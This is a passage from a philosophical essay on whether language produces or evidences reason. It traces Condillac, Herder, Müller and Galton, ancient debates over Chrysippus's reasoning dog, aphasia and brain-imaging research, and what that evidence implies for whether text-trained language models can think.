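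Leibniz would have said the same about a brain. In his system, bodies follow mechanical laws, souls follow their own laws, and God arranged from the beginning for the two to agree. A speaker's brain and mouth would therefore produce the same words without the soul acting on them. Leibniz could still take a neighbour's speech as evidence of a mind, because he trusted God to have matched a soul to that body. Someone who keeps the mill argument but gives up this harmony has to explain why a person's words are better evidence of perception than a model's.

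## Language as the maker of reason

Hobbes thought that a man needs number words to count the strokes of a clock, but he assumed that the man could recall those words at will. The French philosopher Étienne Bonnot de Condillac thought that people acquire even this ability by learning signs. His view is a version of the formation claim, that a creature comes to reason by acquiring language.

### Condillac on signs and attention

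Locke denied that people are born with ideas, and Condillac added that they aren't born with mental abilities either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Étienne Bonnot de Condillac*, he thought people also have to learn from experience how to attend, remember and judge. He illustrated attention with travellers who reach a château by night. At dawn someone opens the shutters for an instant on a view of fields, towns and forests. The travellers have seen all of it, but none of them can say what they saw. If the shutters stay open, they receive no new sensation, but they can look at one part after another and notice how the parts are related.

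Condillac's *Essay on the Origin of Human Knowledge* (1746) argues that words give people control over their attention. Without words, a creature's needs and surroundings direct it. A hungry bear notices an apple tree and remembers eating there, but in his view it cannot decide to think about apples while it lies in its den. Only the tree or the hunger brings apples to mind, and the bear controls neither. People can produce words at will, so a woman who knows the word "apple" can say it to herself in bed, and the idea comes with it. She can then keep hold of the idea, compare it with others, drop it and come back to it. The encyclopedia article *Condillac, Étienne Bonnot* describes having a language as being "the master of one's thought". Condillac calls this control reflection, and he thinks reasoning depends on it.

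Condillac's argument depends on the premise that only signs can bring an absent thing to mind at will. A painter who can picture a friend's face whenever she likes seems to be a counterexample. His best case is arithmetic, where pictures are little help. Nobody can picture 1,000 sheep clearly enough to tell them from 999, so a person who lost the number words would probably lose the idea of the number too. This is a reason to think arithmetic is special, but it does not show that people need words to think about things they can picture, such as apples.

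Condillac also cited a young man from Chartres, deaf from birth, who began to hear in his twenties and learned to talk. Theologians asked what he had previously thought about God and the soul, and he seemed never to have thought about them. This is weak evidence, since nobody had been able to tell him about either, and a person can reason well about everyday matters without having religious ideas.

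Cardinal (1995) explains that signs mattered so much in the *Essay* because they were meant to show how advanced abilities could develop out of sensation alone. Condillac later gave signs a smaller role. In his *Treatise on Sensations* (1754), he imagined a statue that gains one sense at a time, beginning with smell, and learns to attend and compare without words. He had come to suspect that he had underestimated what people can do without language. On this later view, language extends a control that the creature already has to some degree.

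### Rousseau's circle

Condillac had noticed an objection to his theory. A person has to reflect in order to choose a sign, but in his account people learn to reflect by using signs they have chosen. He answered with a story about two children alone in a desert who have no language. One reaches for something, fails to get it and cries out, and the other feels her distress and helps. After this has happened many times, she cries out on purpose to get help, and the cry becomes a sign. Using it makes both children slightly better at reflecting, which helps them invent more signs.

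Rousseau, in *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality Among Men* (1755), objected that Condillac had assumed part of what he wanted to explain, because the children in his account already live together and have reasons to talk. The best-known form of Rousseau's objection is that if people needed speech to learn to think, they needed thought even more to invent speech.

General words made the problem harder. A monkey can go from one nut to the next without any idea of nuts in general. Rousseau supposed that the first speakers gave each oak its own name. To call them all "oak", the speakers had to know what oaks have in common, but he thought nobody could grasp that without general words. He came close to concluding that people could not have invented language unaided, and left the problem to others. In 1766 the Berlin pastor Johann Peter Süssmilch argued that God had taught it to them.

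The circle is less troubling if thought and language both come in degrees. Spinoza addressed a similar puzzle about tools. A smith needs a hammer to forge a hammer, but people got their first hammers by starting with whatever nature gave them and making slightly better tools each time. Condillac's children develop language from cries in the same gradual way. Rousseau could still reply that no number of cries would produce a general word.

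### Herder's sheep

The Berlin Academy offered a prize for an essay on whether people could have invented language by their natural powers. The German philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder won it with his *Treatise on the Origin of Language* (1772), quoted here from Michael Forster's translation in Herder's *Philosophical Writings* (2002).

Herder agreed that a cry is not enough, since animals cry too. He began instead with how people attend to things. When a sheep walks past, a wolf scents a meal, a ram may want to mate with it, and most other animals ignore it. No such instinct grips the human observer, so he is free to dwell on the sheep. It is white, soft and woolly, but its bleat makes the strongest impression. When the sheep comes back and bleats again, he recognises it: "You are the bleating one!" Herder's argument is roughly this:

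1. To recognise a thing distinctly, a person must pick out a mark that sets it apart from other things.
2. Someone who recognises a thing by such a mark is using the mark as a sign.
3. A sign that the soul uses to remember a thing is a word, even if nobody ever says it aloud.
4. So the first act of reflection produces the first word.

It follows that a hermit who never spoke would have a language, as would a man born mute, and that neither thought nor language had to come first. Herder then used the circle against Süssmilch. He argued that pupils who understood God's first word as a word, rather than parroting the noise, were already using reason, so they cannot have got it from the lesson. He thought parents cannot give a child reason either, since they can only point out distinctions that the child has to grasp for itself.

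Premise 3 is the weak one. A dog knows its owner by smell, but Herder would not call the smell a word, because the dog does not dwell on it freely or know that it is paying attention to it. That may be true, but then the difference lies in reflection, and calling its product a word adds little. The hermit's bleat also lacks much of what makes "sheep" a word. Nobody else can correct his use of it, and Herder does not explain how the hermit could combine it with other marks to think that the sheep is *not* in the field. Herder says that the first human thought is already a dialogue within the soul and so prepares a person for dialogue with others, but he gives no separate argument for this.

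To that extent Herder restates the circular problem without solving it. Rousseau wanted to know how creatures that did not yet think came to speak, whereas Herder starts with a creature that can already reflect. He does show that such a creature needs no miracle to begin naming things. But his observer already controls his own attention before the sheep bleats, and Condillac had tried to explain that control through signs. The positions of Condillac and Herder remain central to a broad controversy, according to *Espressione, rappresentazione, giudizio* (Tani, 2024).

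### Hamann and Humboldt

Herder's friend Johann Georg Hamann, a writer and customs official in Königsberg, went further. In an August 1784 letter to Herder, which Martin Heidegger quotes in his essay *Language*, he wrote that even if he were as eloquent as Demosthenes, he would only repeat one thing three times: "reason is language, λόγος". He was convinced of this but still puzzled by it. He called it a marrow-bone that he would gnaw until it killed him, and said that he was still waiting for an angel with a key to the abyss.

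Hamann's phrase equates reason with language, so it differs from the formation claim that language produces reason, because nothing produces itself. Theopolis Institute's *Hamann* (2004) describes his grounds as theological, since he held that creation is a kind of speech. A reader who does not share that belief has less reason to accept that reason is language.

Hamann also accused Immanuel Kant of trying to purify reason of language. The charge may be unfair. *Kant and Herder on Reason's Relation to Language* argues that Kant thought judging always involves expressing a thought in language, and that he criticised philosophers who separated the inner judgement from the sentence.

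The Prussian scholar and statesman Wilhelm von Humboldt offered an explanation of how language could shape thought. In a work published in 1836, after his death, he described language as an activity (*energeia*) and not a finished product (*ergon*). Dictionaries and grammar books record what speakers have done so far. Speakers have a limited stock of sounds and rules but no limit to what they may want to think about, so language must make "infinite use of finite means", a phrase that Chomsky later applied to grammar. Humboldt also argued that people hear their own thoughts when they speak, and so can consider them as they would objects in front of them. For example, a farmer who says aloud that his hay will keep may realize that he has never checked it.

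Humboldt did not resolve the circularity that Rousseau had described. In a lecture of 1820, he said that people are human only through language, but would have had to be human already to invent it. He concluded that language must have arisen all at once, since nobody can understand one word as a word without having the whole of language in them. That premise is hard to believe, because children seem to understand a few words long before the rest.

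### The Rubicon and the retriever

In Victorian England the dispute turned to evolution. Friedrich Max Müller, a German-born scholar of Sanskrit at Oxford, argued in his 1861 lectures that language separates people from all other animals. He called it "our Rubicon" and said that no brute would dare to cross it. In 1873 he added that if a pig ever told him "I am a pig", it would cease to be a pig by saying so.

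Charles Darwin granted part of this in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He thought that nobody could carry on a long and complex train of thought without words, just as nobody could do a long calculation without figures or algebra. But he thought language could have developed gradually. He suggested that some unusually clever ape-like animal might have imitated the growl of a predator to warn its companions. Over many generations, using the voice would have improved the brain, which would in turn have improved the use of the voice. His account resembles Condillac's story of the two children, but it attributes much of the development to natural selection and inherited habit.

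Darwin also thought that dogs reason without language. He described a retriever that could not carry two wounded ducks across a stream at once. She killed one, which she had never been known to do, took the other across, and came back for the dead bird.

In the second edition of *The Descent of Man* (1874), Darwin replied to Müller's claim that only speakers have general concepts. Infants of ten or eleven months quickly learn to connect certain sounds with general ideas, and Darwin found this incredible unless they already had the ideas. This is a good argument against the view that a child has no ideas for its first word to attach to. It is weaker against Condillac, who could agree that the infant already has the idea but say that the word lets the infant recall it at will.

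### Galton's testimony

Müller restated his view in 1887, in a book and in lectures. He declared in *Three Introductory Lectures on the Science of Thought*, "No reason without language, no language without reason." He said that a Greek would have found this easy to accept, because the word *logos* covered both. Following Hobbes, he defined thinking as adding and subtracting, and he challenged his readers to reckon without numbers. He also held that no one could think of a dog without mentally using the word "dog" or its equivalent in another language.

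Francis Galton, a scientist who had collected reports of people's mental imagery, answered in the journal *Nature* that he constantly thought without words. He repaired mechanical devices, planned billiard shots and fenced without using words in his mind. When he thought of a dog, the name disappeared, and he felt as if someone had told him that a dog was about to come round the corner. To find how many times a clock strikes in twelve hours, he wrote the numbers from 1 upwards and, beneath them, the numbers from 12 downwards. Each of the twelve columns adds up to 13, so the answer is half of 12 × 13, or 78. He worked this out without mental words. He found writing difficult because he had to translate his thoughts into language.

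Müller replied that billiards and fencing are not thinking, since a cat can fence and a beaver can build. In the other cases, he argued, words must have been present, because Galton had said that he could "inhibit" them. He compared this to a passenger who hands a cabman half a crown without pronouncing "two shillings and sixpence" but still has the words.

Galton's best argument in reply came from a time when he was considering whether removing a tobacconist's shop would make room for a new street. He pictured the row of houses without the shop, and found that he also had to suppress the memory of its smell. The smell arose by association and had nothing to do with the problem, and he said that his words often arose in the same way. He had also met Müller's own definition of thinking, because taking one shop away from a row is subtraction. Müller answered by repeating the claim in dispute,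 that Galton could not have thought of the shop without some name for it, even if only "thing".

Müller also counted more and more things as words. When a correspondent mentioned the mutes of the sultan's palace in Constantinople, who talked in signs and followed politics closely, Müller said that signs count, which is reasonable for sign languages. He also called the castle in chess a "thought-word" because its moves follow from what people have agreed that it is. But if a chess piece counts as a word because of how a player uses it, Galton's picture of the street might count as well. Müller's theory would then be consistent with Galton's testimony, but only because it no longer ruled out anything Galton had said.

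The biologist George Romanes pointed out that Müller was defending two different claims. The first was that people must rehearse words whenever they think. The second was that people need words to build their concepts, as builders need scaffolding, but can do without the words later. Galton's testimony counts against the first claim, if readers trust his account of his own mind. It cannot refute the second, because he had learned to talk long before he learned to fence. Refuting the second claim would require finding a creature that reasons and has never had a language. Müller insisted that he had never meant the first claim, though he had given Galton good reason to think he had.

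Another correspondent, Arthur Ebbels, raised Rousseau's circular problem again, writing that if thought and language each required the other, people could have acquired them only by a miracle. Müller answered with a theory of how words began. In this theory, people who dig together grunt as they dig, become aware of the grunt, and then make it again to recall the digging. Later they add to it to name the hole. But this means people are aware of their own repeated acts before they have any word. Müller could deny that this awareness is thought only because he had defined thought as something that uses names.

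### A learner that begins with words

Herder wrote that "no breathing machine but a creature taking awareness invented language". He was objecting to theories that derived language from cries, and had no talking machine in mind. But his remark reflects an assumption he shared with Condillac, that language acts on a creature that already has sensations and needs. Herder's observer can also reflect. A person who applies the formation claim to a language model has to argue that language can produce reason without sensations, needs or this ability to reflect, because learning a language is all the model has in common with the child.

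The word "attention" can mislead here, because engineers also use it to name a part of the network in most language models. As the network processes each token, this part gives weights to the earlier tokens, and those with larger weights affect the result more. In a sentence about a sheep that strayed because it was hungry, the network may give "sheep" a large weight when it processes "it". This is a kind of selection, as when Condillac's travellers look at one part of the view. But the travellers look at what interests them, and Condillac thought interests grow out of pleasure and pain. The network calculates its weights in a way that training has shaped, and nothing in this description implies that the model feels pleasure or pain, or that it is aware of attending, which Herder required.

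Müller's theory seems more favourable to a machine. He called reason "the growth of centuries", the language that people have slowly developed over their whole history. A model trained on a large share of what people have written can draw on more of that inheritance than any one reader could. But he also held that no one truly speaks who does not think, so he would have to say either that the model thinks or that it does not truly speak. He could defend the second answer from his lectures, where he says that knowledge needs a percept, a concept and a name together, and that a name alone is mere sound. A model trained only on text would lack the percepts, as it would on Hobbes's account.

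None of this proves that a machine without sensations cannot reason. The formation claim describes how reason develops in creatures like us, and a different kind of thing might develop it in another way. But if language gives a creature control of its attention and memory, the creature should also do better when it is not talking. Researchers could test this by building two identical robots with cameras, training only one of them on language as well, and comparing how they sort unfamiliar objects or find their way back to a hidden one. If the robot with language did better, words would have helped it in some of the ways Condillac said they help a child. The psychologist Gary Lupyan has defended a modern version of the formation claim for people.

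Such a robot could also acquire its abilities in an order that Condillac never considered. His statue begins with the smell of a rose, and a child sees, touches and wants many things before it says its first word. A model can learn from millions of pages about roses before anyone connects it to a camera. We cannot learn from children's development whether words can organise sensations that arrive so late.

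## Reason without speech: animals and people with aphasia

Chrysippus, the Stoic who denied that crows really speak, also described a dog that seems to use logic. The dog is tracking an animal and reaches a place where the road divides into three. It sniffs along two of the branches, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing it. Sextus Empiricus preserved the story, which appears in Mary Mills Patrick's *Sextus Empiricus and Greek Scepticism* (1899), along with the reasoning that the dog seems to follow:

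1. The animal took branch A, branch B or branch C.
2. It did not take A.
3. It did not take B.
4. So it took C.

The Stoics counted this as a form of their fifth "indemonstrable", one of five patterns of argument they thought too basic to need proof. Its simplest version is "either *p* or *q*; not *p*; so *q*". A dog could choose by smell alone if it sniffed all three branches, but this one acts on a conclusion about a branch it has not smelled. If it reached that conclusion by inference, a creature without speech can reason.

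### Whether the dog reasons

Chrysippus did not think the dog could reason. According to Sextus, he said that the dog reasons in this way "potentially". The Greek word, *dynamei* in the text printed in Brito's *Sexto Empírico e os animais* (2018), can also mean "in effect", so he probably meant that the dog behaves as if it had reasoned. Porphyry reports in *On abstinence from animal food* that the Stoics denied animals reason altogether, not just good reasoning. Denying them only good reasoning would not have separated animals from humans, since the Stoics thought that almost no human being reasons well and still called everyone rational.

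The Stoics therefore needed another explanation of the dog's behavior, and probability can provide one. Suppose the dog at first expects the prey equally on each branch and misses a fresh scent one time in ten. If the prey took C, the dog is certain to smell nothing on A and B. If the prey took A or B, there is only a one-in-ten chance that the dog will smell nothing on both. Once the dog has smelled nothing on A and B, the relative chances of A, B and C are 0.1 to 0.1 to 1, so the probability of C is 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 83%. A dog whose expectations shifted in this way would run down C without any thought containing "or" or "not".

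Chrysippus could say that such a dog doesn't reason, because it never grasps that C follows from anything. But people say a doctor is reasoning when she judges two illnesses unlikely and treats the patient for a third, and she is also going by probabilities. Whether the dog reasons depends on whether it takes the missing scent as support for going down C, and an observer can't tell that from watching it run.

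### How ancient writers used the case

Sextus told the story to make fun of the Stoics. He wanted to show that people have no good reason to trust their own impressions above those of animals, and he chose the dog because people thought it the most contemptible animal. He took everything the Stoics said made up inner logos and found it in the dog. The dog goes after what suits it and shrinks from the whip. It has the art of hunting. It even has justice, because it gives others what they deserve, wagging its tail at its household and driving off strangers. Sextus showed that the Stoics had described inner logos so loosely that a dog could have it, though he did not prove, or need to prove, that dogs reason.

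He spends less time on uttered logos. Dogs make one sound when they drive someone off and others when they howl, are beaten or greet a friend, so he thinks they may well have a language that people do not understand. He also observes that nobody would call a man irrational just because he was mute.

Philo of Alexandria, a Jewish philosopher of the first century AD, took the Stoic side in a work on animals. He was answering his nephew Alexander, who later became prefect of Egypt, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philo of Alexandria*. Alexander cites a hound like Chrysippus's as evidence of reason. Philo replies that, by this standard, anyone who looks for anything is using the fifth indemonstrable. His reply overlooks that the hound takes the last route without sniffing it. A man who finds two of his three pockets empty and says, without checking, that his key is in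 the third has drawn a conclusion, whereas he would need no logic to find it by feeling in all three.

Plutarch, who thought that animals do reason, rejected the example on different grounds. In his dialogue *De sollertia animalium* ("On the Cleverness of Animals"), a speaker called Aristotimus says that the dog simply smells which way its prey went, yet he has just credited a fox with a chain of inferences. Thracians crossing a frozen river would send a fox ahead, and it would put its ear to the ice and stop if it heard water. Aristotimus thinks the fox reasons that what makes a noise is moving, what moves is not frozen, what is not frozen is liquid, and what is liquid gives way. But a fox could also have learned to keep off ice that gurgles, so his objection to the dog's logic also applies to the fox's.

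The dialogue also includes a general Stoic argument that rational creatures must have irrational ones as their opposite, just as mortal things have immortal ones. *The Spectrum of Animal Rationality in Plutarch* explains how another speaker, Autobulus, responds. He says that lifeless things already provide the opposite. If living creatures had to be divided into rational and irrational, then by the same reasoning they would have to be divided into those that perceive and those that don't, yet every animal perceives. Plutarch holds that reason comes in degrees, and he compares an animal's intellect to a dim and clouded eye that still sees.

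Porphyry makes the fullest case that animals have both inner and uttered logos. He defines uttered logos as a sound made with the tongue that signifies what is going on in the soul. He argues that animals make such sounds even if people cannot understand them, just as Greeks cannot understand Scythians. A hunter can tell from his dog's bark whether the dog is looking for a hare, has found one or has lost the scent. Porphyry kept a tame partridge at Carthage that answered him with a sound unlike its usual call, and only when he had spoken first.

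As evidence that animals have inner logos, Porphyry cites the dog at the crossroads. To the objection that animals do such things by nature, since nobody teaches them, he replies that people have their reason by nature too. People may have more reason than animals, he argues, but animals can still have some, just as partridges can fly even though hawks fly higher. He wanted to persuade readers that justice extends to animals and that killing them for food is wrong. Elsewhere he calls animals irrational, so scholars disagree about how far he believed these arguments.

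His definition of uttered logos is too broad to support the evidence claim. It includes a dog's yelp of pain, which shows that the dog is hurt but not that it reasons. His case therefore depends on the dog at the crossroads, which people disputed for a long time. Aberdein recounts that two Cambridge scholars debated it before the king in 1615. John Preston defended the dog's logic, while Matthew Wren credited its sense of smell. The moderator agreed with Wren, but the king agreed with Preston.

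### People who have lost language

Sextus used the word *aphasia* for a sceptic's refusal to affirm or deny anything. Doctors now use it for a loss of language caused by brain damage, usually from a stroke. People with severe aphasia cannot form or understand sentences. They can still point, move objects and write numbers, so researchers can give them problems to solve.

In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with severe aphasia whose grasp of grammar was badly damaged. All three could still do arithmetic, including subtraction, where the order of the numbers matters, and sums with brackets, which have to be worked out in a certain order. A person who has lost the grammar of sentences can therefore still follow similar rules about order and grouping in arithmetic.

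Other researchers have tested whether people with aphasia understand what someone else believes. In a typical test, a woman puts a coin in a box and leaves, and someone moves it to a drawer. The patient has to show where she will look when she returns. The correct answer is the box, because she still believes the coin is there. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*, mention one man with little grammar who passed such a test after training in what it required. Another person with severe aphasia also passed a harder version about what one person thinks another believes. In a third study, five people with aphasia managed a task that involved combining spatial landmarks, which some psychologists had thought impossible without language, though the researchers added that language probably helps.

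These are small numbers, but one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that nobody can reason without language. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) list many more abilities that some people with severe aphasia have kept, including formal logic, reasoning about causes, planning and finding their way. They say that researchers checked that the patients had lost words and grammar, not just the ability to speak or hear. Such a patient would fail Descartes's language test even if allowed to use signs instead of speech.

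### A quiet language network

Brain imaging provides evidence from people who have not lost language. Functional MRI tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Researchers first find each volunteer's language areas by comparing activity during a language task, such as reading sentences, with activity during a similar task without language, such as reading nonsense words. These areas, mostly in the left half of the brain, respond to speech, writing and signing, and are active when a person understands or produces sentences. Volunteers then do a different task while the researchers measure activity in the same areas.

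Fedorenko and her colleagues report that the language areas are "largely 'silent'" while people do arithmetic and logic, hold things in memory, read computer code, think about other people's beliefs or judge what objects and events mean. Other areas are active instead, including one network that responds to many kinds of demanding problems and another that responds when people think about other minds.

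This is strong evidence against the identity claim, even if inner speech can be unconscious, as Kompa allows. Kompa's definition still requires the thinker to select words, and the brain areas that handle words show little activity while people solve logic problems. The evidence also makes it much harder to believe Müller, who insisted that Galton must have been using words without noticing them. Scans can miss faint or very brief activity, but silently composing sentences throughout a problem should produce more than that.

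Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for thought, and that its main function is communication. They limit the claim that it isn't necessary to the kinds of thinking tested so far, and allow that others may need language. The evidence supports their conclusions within that limit.

Some people with genetic conditions such as Williams syndrome have nearly typical language along with an intellectual disability, and brain damage can harm a person's reasoning while leaving language intact. These cases show that good language does not guarantee good reasoning. But people with Williams syndrome do think. They can tell someone that they are hungry because they missed lunch, and mean it. A counterexample to the claim that language is evidence of reason would be someone who talks sensibly but does not reason at all, and none of these cases is like that.

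### Stroke patients who reason less well

Baldo and her colleagues tested larger groups and reached a different conclusion. In their first experiment, they compared 60 people who had had a single stroke in the left half of the brain, 37 with aphasia and 23 without. The participants arranged pictures into a story, such as the stages of cooking a meal. They also pointed to what was missing from a drawing, such as a number from a keypad, and matched photographs of faces. In a second experiment, 81 people, 46 of them with aphasia, sorted cards by colour, shape or number. The examiner said only "correct" or "incorrect" and sometimes changed the rule without telling them.

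| Task | People with aphasia | People without aphasia |
|---|---|---|
| Putting pictures in story order | 34.8% | 60.8% |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 49.0% | 68.5% |
| Matching faces | 81% | 84% |
| Sorting cards (categories completed, out of six) | 2.6 | 4.4 |

After the researchers adjusted the scores for differences such as age and education, the groups still differed reliably on the story and card-sorting tasks, but not on the missing-parts or faces tasks. The researchers infer that language helps people reason, perhaps because people talk themselves through hard problems. They say misunderstood instructions can't explain the results, because patients got the first easy items right and only one person completed no categories in card sorting. People who understood speech less well tended to do worse at card sorting, with a correlation of 0.46.

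There are three reasons for caution. The groups differed by 26 percentage points on the story task and 19.5 on missing parts, so the contrast between a reasoning task and a perceptual one is less sharp than it sounds. By the test's norms, five of the 37 people with aphasia were clearly impaired at ordering pictures, but seven were clearly impaired at finding missing parts. Their strokes had also damaged about four times as much of the brain, on average, as the other group's strokes. The researchers adjusted for the amount of damage but not its location, and Fedorenko and her colleagues observe that areas for language lie close to areas for other kinds of thinking, so a single stroke can harm both.

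Baldo and her colleagues have better evidence from healthy adults, who do worse at some reasoning tasks while repeating nonsense syllables aloud. Tapping a rhythm disturbs them much less, so distraction alone does not explain the effect. This seems to conflict with the finding that the language areas are quiet during reasoning, but the two findings may concern different parts of the brain. Fedorenko and her colleagues distinguish the language network from a nearby area that plans the movements of speech and is not sensitive to meaning. People who mutter a rule to themselves to remember it may rely partly on that area, which repeating nonsense syllables would keep busy.

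The neuroanatomist Jill Bolte Taylor, who lost much of her language in a stroke, later described a "dramatic silence" in her head. She said that she could still think in pictures, but that she no longer thought in the same way and found it harder to reason through problems. Her account and the group results suggest that language helps many people reason, even though some people reason well without it.

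### Growing up without a language

These patients all had language before their strokes, so they may have used it to build the concepts they kept. People who never had a language would be a better test of the formation claim.

Deaf children whose hearing parents do not know a sign language may go for years without any language they can perceive. Baldo and her colleagues describe a woman they call Chelsea, who was deaf from birth and grew up in a remote area without hearing aids, schooling or sign language. Her family communicated with her by pointing and miming, and she did household chores and looked after younger children. At 32 she received hearing aids and began to learn English. She learned many words but very little grammar.

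Over the next nine years, Chelsea took several standard tests. She was average or better at finding missing parts, copying patterns with blocks and doing jigsaws. She always scored in the impaired range at putting pictures in story order, although she solved the first item and so seems to have understood the task. On the Raven's Matrices test, she solved every item that asked her to complete a visual pattern, but only 20% of those that required working out how several shapes were related. Her parents and two sisters scored in the normal range, and neither parent had gone beyond ninth grade.

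The researchers argue that a lack of schooling would have lowered all her scores, but schooling may matter more for some tasks than for others. For example, children learn from comics that pictures in a row show successive moments, but people can learn how pieces fit together just by handling broken crockery. Chelsea is also a single case. Her results make it plausible that growing up without language makes abstract relations harder to grasp, but they also show a great deal of competent thought in someone who had no language for 32 years.

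Number words provide a clearer case. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues reported on four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional sign language and used their own gestures instead. They had jobs, handled money and lived among people who count. Yet when they described a group of more than three things, they often held up the wrong number of fingers. They also made mistakes when they tried to lay out as many objects as someone else had. They were usually close, so they had a rough sense of how many there were but no way to be exact.

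Hobbes and Condillac would have predicted this, but it does not show that exact number requires words. Fedorenko and her colleagues observe that the numeral "9" is a symbol but not necessarily a linguistic one. A person could learn exact numbers from tally marks or an abacus. It seems that people need some learned system of symbols to think exactly about larger numbers, and that most get one by learning to count in words.

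### Separate networks and the formation of thought

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, accept that adults' language areas are quiet during much of their thinking. They deny that this settles what language does for thought. Their argument is roughly this:

1. As people become expert in a language, their brains come to handle sounds and grammar in specialised areas.
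2. Language can shape how other areas work, either while a person is learning or by influencing them later.
3. So separate areas in adults do not show that language played no part in forming their thought.

The argument is sound but limited. Someone who learned to type by looking at the keys may later type without looking. Tracking their eyes then would not show that looking had ever mattered.

Lupyan and colleagues report that deaf children without a conventional sign language have trouble understanding other people's beliefs, but that adults who lose language have no pronounced trouble. They suggest that people learn what others think largely by being told, and keep the ability to understand beliefs even when they can no longer understand speech. They also cite experiments in which language influences perception and learning. People learn new categories more easily when the categories have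 names. In one study, hearing a word helped people see a picture of the thing it named that they would otherwise have missed.

Fedorenko and her colleagues had already answered part of this. They say that the language areas are separate from the reasoning areas even in young children, which suggests that children do not begin by thinking with the language areas. This is weak evidence against Lupyan and his colleagues, because the children were about four and had been talking for some time. It also concerns where thinking happens, while Lupyan and his colleagues are asking where the concepts used in thinking came from.

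Fedorenko and her colleagues have a better argument from people who grew up without language, who can still learn mathematics, work out chains of causes and learn a great deal about the world, although some of their abilities develop late. So the strong version of the formation claim, that nobody can reason without first acquiring language, is almost certainly false. The evidence leaves open a weaker version, that language makes some kinds of reasoning much easier to acquire. The two groups disagree about why. Fedorenko and her colleagues stress that people get information through language. Lupyan and his colleagues think that language also changes how people think, because each word gives the learner an abstraction that earlier speakers had already worked out.

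### Formal and functional competence in language models

Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova, Fedorenko and colleagues applied the evidence about brains to language models in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024). They distinguished formal competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, which is understanding and using language in the world. Someone with formal competence knows that "the keys to the cabinet are on the table" is grammatical and "the keys to the cabinet is on the table" is not. To work out the keys' location from a conversation, they need functional competence, which draws on memory, reasoning and knowledge of other people.

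They judged that models had developed strong formal competence but performed unevenly on functional tasks, which often required special training or help from other software. They suggested that to use language as people do, a model might have to develop separate mechanisms for formal and functional competence, as human brains have.

Lupyan and his colleagues object to the way this distinction separates language from thought. They accept that a model probably uses different mechanisms to make a verb agree with its noun and to diagnose a patient, because the tasks have different requirements. But a model that diagnoses patients learned about diseases from text, so its skill at diagnosis depends on language. They add that a chain of thought often improves a model's performance on such tasks, even though it provides only more language and no experience of the world. In a preprint of the article,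 Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) also say that the models' performance does not support the distinction.

That last objection goes too far. A system could have formal competence and very little functional competence, and early language models, which wrote fluent paragraphs but failed at simple sums, came close. Later models are far better at sums, but developers trained many of them on problems with checkable answers as well as on predicting text. This fits Mahowald and his colleagues' view that functional competence takes something extra, but it also fits Lupyan's view, because the models still write their solutions largely in words. The distinction remains useful to anyone who wants to infer reason from speech, because the problems a machine can solve are better evidence of reasoning than its grammar, which was never much evidence.

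### What the human evidence implies for machines

It is tempting to argue from people with aphasia to language models like this:

1. People can think without language.
2. So language and thought are different things.
3. A language model learns only from language.
4. So a language model cannot think.

That people with aphasia can think without language does not show that a system trained only on language cannot think. A woman may know the way to the station without ever having seen a map, but a stranger who has only a map may still find it. The argument also needs the premise that nothing can learn to think from language alone. People with aphasia cannot support that premise, because they show what remains when language is lost, and nobody has studied a human being who had language and nothing else.

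The claim that language is not sufficient for thought does not help either. It means only that a speaker may have good language and reason badly. Other speakers with good language could still reason well, and a system that began with language could develop beyond it.

Predicting text may also require more than knowledge of a language. Suppose a model has to continue a story in which a hound sniffs the left-hand road and the middle one, finds nothing, and runs down another. A model trained on the story of Chrysippus's dog can produce "the right-hand road" from memory. Memory helps less with a new story in which someone has opened four of five locked chests and found them empty. Training text contains many passages in which people rule out possibilities, so a network that had a general way of doing this would predict them better than one that had stored each case. Researchers can investigate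 whether a particular model has learned such a method, for example by changing the number of chests or adding irrelevant details, but they cannot settle the question with studies of aphasia.

Lupyan and his colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that a powerful enough learner can recover from language much of the structure of the world it describes. But their evidence about people comes from learners who could see and touch things before they had words for them, so it doesn't show what words can do for a learner without senses. They propose comparing networks trained on language with networks trained only on other material, such as images, and predict that the networks without language would struggle with analogies and with understanding other minds.

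If that prediction were right, it would suggest that language is an unusually good source of those abilities. If it were wrong, and a network that had never processed a word did just as well, that network would be another example, alongside Porphyry's dog, of reason without speech. A network trained on language might still reason in that case, because there can be more than one way to learn to reason.

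## Reason as the exchange of reasons between speakers

Most of the evidence from animals and from people with aphasia concerns individuals solving problems alone. Isocrates, who taught rhetoric in Athens in the fourth century BC, began instead with people arguing with one another. In *Nicocles or the Cyprians*, he says that the power to persuade lifted people out of the life of wild beasts and helped them found cities, make laws and invent arts. He adds that people use the same arguments when they deliberate alone as when they persuade others in public. He calls people eloquent if they can speak before a crowd, and wise if they "most skilfully debate their problems in their own minds".

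The social claim, that reason consists in speakers giving and asking for reasons, holds only if solitary reasoning depends in some way on public reasoning. A widow deciding whether to sell a field might tell herself that the price is good, and then object that her son will want the land. Her brother could have raised the same objection aloud. Perhaps people learn to raise objections silently because they have heard others raise them aloud. Isocrates does not say whether solitary or public reasoning came first.

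Isocrates also held that speech is evidence of a mind. He wrote that people take speaking well as "the surest index of a sound understanding". This comes from a speech he wrote for Nicocles, a king in Cyprus, so anyone who judged the king's understanding by the speech would have been judging Isocrates's understanding instead.

### Davidson on having beliefs

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982) that only a creature that interprets other speakers can have beliefs. He discussed the philosopher Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak, fails to see it swerve up a maple, and barks up at the oak. Malcolm said the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson asked whether the dog also thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, which happens to be the oak. For a person these are different beliefs,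 but it is hard to say what would make them different for the dog. He also doubted that a creature could think of anything as a tree without many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and burn.

Davidson admitted that these doubts suggest only that there is probably not much thought without language. His main argument was roughly this:

1. A creature that has desires, fears or intentions also has beliefs.
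2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. To have that concept, a creature must grasp that a belief can be false even though the believer holds it.
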